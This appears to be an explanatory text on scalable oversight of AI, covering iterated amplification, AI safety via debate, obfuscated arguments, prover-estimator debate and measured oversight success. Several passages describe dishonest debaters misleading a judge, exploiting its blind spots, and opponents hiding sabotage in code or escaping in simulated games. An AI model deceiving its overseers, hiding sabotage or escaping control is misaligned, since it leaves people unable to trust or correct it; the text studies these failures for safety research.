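At first the copies' answers are useless, and the person can answer only simple questions. Once the learner has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. The loop closely resembles Expert Iteration, with the assisted person in place of the search, but there is no final score to correct it. The only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers. To save the person's time, a second network learns to imitate this splitting and combining, and produces the learner's training data.

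In DAgger, amplification would change the step in which the expert labels the learner's states. For state s, an assisted person gives

label(s) = H(s, X(q₁), …, X(qₖ)),

where q₁ to qₖ are the subquestions, X(q) is the current learner's answer to q, and H is the person's way of turning all this into a label. Suppose a software agent has spent 40 turns editing the wrong file. The person might ask one copy of the learner which functions the failing test calls, and another where the program first produces a wrong value. If both answers point to a different file, the label is "open that file". Christiano and colleagues trained on separate questions instead of whole runs and left imitation learning for later work.

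### One question through two rounds

One of the paper's test problems shows how this works. A list gives the jump from each number: 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The task is to find the number reached after four jumps from 1. Suppose the person has time to look up only two jumps.

In round one, the learner is untrained, so four-jump questions are too hard. But the person can answer every two-jump question with two lookups. For example, two jumps from 1 lead to 5, and two jumps from 5 lead to 6. The learner trains on these answers.

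In round two, the person splits the four jumps into two pairs. One copy of the learner reports that two jumps from 1 lead to 5. Another reports that two jumps from 5 lead to 6. The person answers 6, which is correct, and the learner trains to answer four-jump questions in a single step. In the next round, the person will split eight jumps in half the same way.

Now suppose that in round one the learner wrongly learned that two jumps from 1 lead to 2. In round two, the person asks about two jumps from 2, gets the correct answer, 4, and gives that as the result. The person made no mistake, but the label is wrong, and any eight-jump question that uses it will probably get a wrong label too.

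No two numbers on the list lead to the same place, so a single wrong subanswer always spoils the result. If the learner is right about 99% of two-jump questions, its errors are independent and never cancel, and it copies its labels exactly, its accuracy falls like this:

| Jumps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 98.0% |
| 8 | 96.1% |
| 16 | 92.3% |
| 32 | 85.1% |

An error of 1% grows to a label error rate η of about 15% after four doublings. In the actual tests, accuracy fell only slightly with each level. One likely reason is that the computer used each label about ten times before replacing it. As the learner got better at short questions, the new labels for long ones improved too. In DAgger, a wrong label would stay in the dataset.

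The person can also catch some errors by checking how the subanswers fit together. When the task is to find the shortest path between two points, the splitting procedure gets the first point on the path from a subanswer and then tests whether that point is next to the start. If it isn't, the procedure returns a question mark instead of an answer.

### What the 2018 tests found

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks, using a short program in place of the person. The program could split each kind of question into smaller ones but could not solve the task efficiently by splitting alone.

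| Question | Times the program had to split a question |
|---|---|
| What is the value of x, when x depends on other variables with definitions of their own? | 6,000 |
| Where do k jumps from this number lead? | 7,000 |
| What do all the table entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing this one? | 20,000 |
| How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |

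The learner solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a network trained on correct answers, and with about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If teaching a learner to split questions really takes so many fewer examples than teaching it to answer them, experts could supervise a lot of training in a modest amount of time, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

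The tests are good evidence that the loop can run stably without an outside score, but they give no evidence that people can split the questions that matter, because each task came with a split known to work. As an example of a real question, Christiano and colleagues describe comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person could ask about cost, usefulness and risks, then split each further, down to which groups of riders each design would serve badly. Combining the answers takes value judgments, which the learner is supposed to pick up along the way. They argue that the split needn't be efficient, since any improvement over the learner working alone gives it something to learn from.

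### Questions that may not split

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes that perfect training with amplification would produce a system that behaves like a huge tree of people, who each answer one small question and consult the people below them. If some problems require a flash of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, amplification won't solve them.

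Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, presses this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. Inventing Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks, takes a real understanding of calculus. He suspects that any number of these workers could invent it only by carrying out steps they don't understand, like clerks operating a computer by hand. Their good intentions would then be no protection, since nobody could tell whether the result was harmful.

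Christiano agrees that a system made of well-meaning parts can still go wrong. The plan is to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing harmful goals and combine them in ways that add ability without adding such goals. Christiano thinks the two of them disagree about how far mental work can be divided, and proposes settling this with experiments on simple tasks where their expectations differ.

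Yudkowsky also contrasts amplification with AlphaGo, where the game's result showed whether more search produced better moves. Without such a result, a system that consults itself for longer may just settle on an opinion. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but expects people's answers to become good enough eventually.

Another objection is that an AI's work may have hidden side effects. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would add no such side effects, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI capable of one would already be dangerously powerful, and that an imitation good enough to fool people could still hide anything they can't detect. Christiano doesn't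 rely on perfect imitation. He hopes that an amplified overseer, smarter than the learner and able to look inside it, could recognize harmful side effects, though he calls this a hard problem in its own right.

A person comparing transit designs could get a correct answer to every subquestion and still choose badly because they forgot to ask about flooding. The five tasks from 2018 did not test for such omissions, because the program that split the questions never left anything out.

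### How a debate works

In debate, an opponent has a reason to bring up the flooding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI systems against each other:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
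4. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so each debater trains to win.

The debaters may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Each side picks the objection it considers strongest instead of listing everything in favor of each place, so the judge reads only one line of argument out of a vast number.

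Unlike a lone AI critic, a debater who knows of a decisive flaw loses by not pointing it out. Amplification relies on the person to think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent looks for them.

### Why a limited judge might be enough

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 170. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and gives 95 below 500 and 75 above. The second figure is two too high, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice must then divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 511, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge finds that 511 is 7 × 73, and Alice loses.

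The judge has checked about ten additions and one number instead of a thousand numbers. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 rounds would be enough. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start, because Bob then has no error to point out.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They replace the judge with a program H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q, for example as its square or cube.

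| Judge's task | Formula | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | H(q) | P |
| Check one proposed answer x | there is an x for which H(q, x) holds | NP |
| Hear an answer x and a rebuttal y | there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds | Σ₂P |
| Hear a debate whose length grows polynomially with the question | the same pattern with many turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a judge for which perfectly played debates end with the right answer. In theory, amplification can solve the same problems, because PSPACE can also be defined by repeatedly splitting a problem.

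The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the proof only an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge doesn't by itself limit what debate can decide, but people may not be reliable enough even for the last small step. Many arguments also combine several pieces of weak evidence, which are harder to add up than primes.

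### Tests of debate

The first experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its bright pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest side won, averaged over both orders of play.

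| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column counts the liar as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked, which makes the honest side's lead impressive. Requiring the liar to commit to a claim greatly affected the results.

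With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered, but in the debates the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a line. Debate removed many scattered errors but also led the liar to exploit the judge's consistent weaknesses.

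Irving and colleagues also tried a version of debate with people. The judge had to decide whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They report that lying was extremely difficult, but this was informal play, not a controlled study.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help, in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had without it. So people can get useful help from an unreliable source, at least when it isn't trying to mislead them.

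Later experiments mostly used language models as debaters and judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which help from stronger models could improve a judge's accuracy. In their own tests, two models argued opposite sides for three rounds before a judge that couldn't see the source text. On the TruthfulQA question set, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. Two other sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, the capability of the judge or debaters made little difference.

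Model judges may not share people's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggest using several judges, selecting better ones, and giving them instructions and practice. Researchers still have this concern, judging by the titles of *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

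### Flaws that neither side can find

A liar can also beat an honest opponent in front of a perfect judge. Let x be the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice, the liar, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he soon has to defend a guess about which range contains a factor.

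Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments, so debaters in training may well discover them.

One solution is to make the debaters write out their whole case in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even if a dishonest opponent uses vastly more. But for a large program, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

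The 2025 paper keeps the short debates but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now only estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a part where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that part, and a person judges the last part.

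Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false and neither side knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each statement is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, since he is saying that there is one error and it could be anywhere. If Alice picks a statement and says that 90% is too low, the rules for the last round give her 0.1 if the statement is true and cost her 0.9 if it is false. On average she gets

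0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". She would have to know where the flaw is to profit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can hardly exploit, using not much more computation than she does.

Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every part a little, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives such doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the positive studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. The claim that x has no factor in any of ten ranges has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each range is enough to make the conclusion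 certainly false. A higher ρ means a smaller guaranteed reward for an honest Alice, and the method saves work over checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the judge will reject it. This is the safer mistake, but it could exclude much careful reasoning in which every step matters. The number of parts also has to be small, because Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

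In July 2026, the team corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the definition of stability. The corrected theorem still assumes that the judge's final verdict is right, so it offers no protection if the judge is biased about the last small question.

### When the gap in ability widens

Engels and colleagues asked how well a weaker AI system can oversee a much stronger one. They measured language models' general ability by their Elo ratings in a public ranking of chatbots, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten contests out of eleven. They then had models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role grew with general ability.

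| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best of the four games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. If developers trained a learner on verdicts as poor as those from debate, η would be about 48%. Predicted success in all four games falls further as the gap grows.

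These predictions already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. A smaller gap between models makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If five checks each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, and the table shows results for that number.

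The figures come from simplified games with models that are now old and opponents prompted to deceive. The debates also used a basic protocol, without the later protections against obfuscated arguments, and a better protocol might do much better. But the results count against assuming that debate will work at any gap in ability just because a theorem about perfect play sets no limit on that gap.

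More hopefully, Engels and colleagues also conclude from the fitted lines that improving the judge should help in debates, because the judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' success did not. For hidden flaws in code, the opponent gained more from extra ability than the overseer did. However, stronger opponents did better mostly because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the sabotage better.

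### Slow verdicts and fast actions

Amplification and debate mainly address one of the four demands in "label any state", the need to know the right action. They can also help a person see the state, since the person can consult small parts of a document or record too long for anyone to read in full. They can't help when the state is past recovery, as when a bicycle is already falling, and they make it harder to answer in time.

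The acrobatic drone's network issued about 100 commands a second. If the judge needed one minute of debate for each command, labeling ten seconds of flight would take almost 17 hours. A driver whose car has started to slide would not have time for even one debate.

The verdicts can still be useful if they come before the learner needs them. Irving and colleagues' debaters hold one debate per action in training, but after training they can stop once they have given their answers. A network that predicts the judge's decisions can also decide most of the training debates. In amplification, the learner eventually answers directly, without asking subquestions. In both methods the slow work happens in advance, and the learner has to apply the results on its own.

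Meeting halfway can be adapted to systems already in use. The learner usually acts on its own. Sometimes, at random or because another system flags a possible error, it pauses before an action takes effect, and a person works out what to do with the help of AI assistants. This could suit a software agent about to delete a database, but not a moving car, which can't wait for a person to decide.

Engineers would have to use the recording to debate the icy bend that HG-DAgger's driver misjudged. One debater could argue that the car's approach to the bend was safe, and the other could point to the air temperature and a faint change in the tires' grip. If the judge agreed that the car should have slowed down, slowing down would become the label, and the learner could brake earlier on the next bend like it. This works only if a debater notices the ice in the data and the next icy bend looks enough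 like this one for the learner to recognize it.
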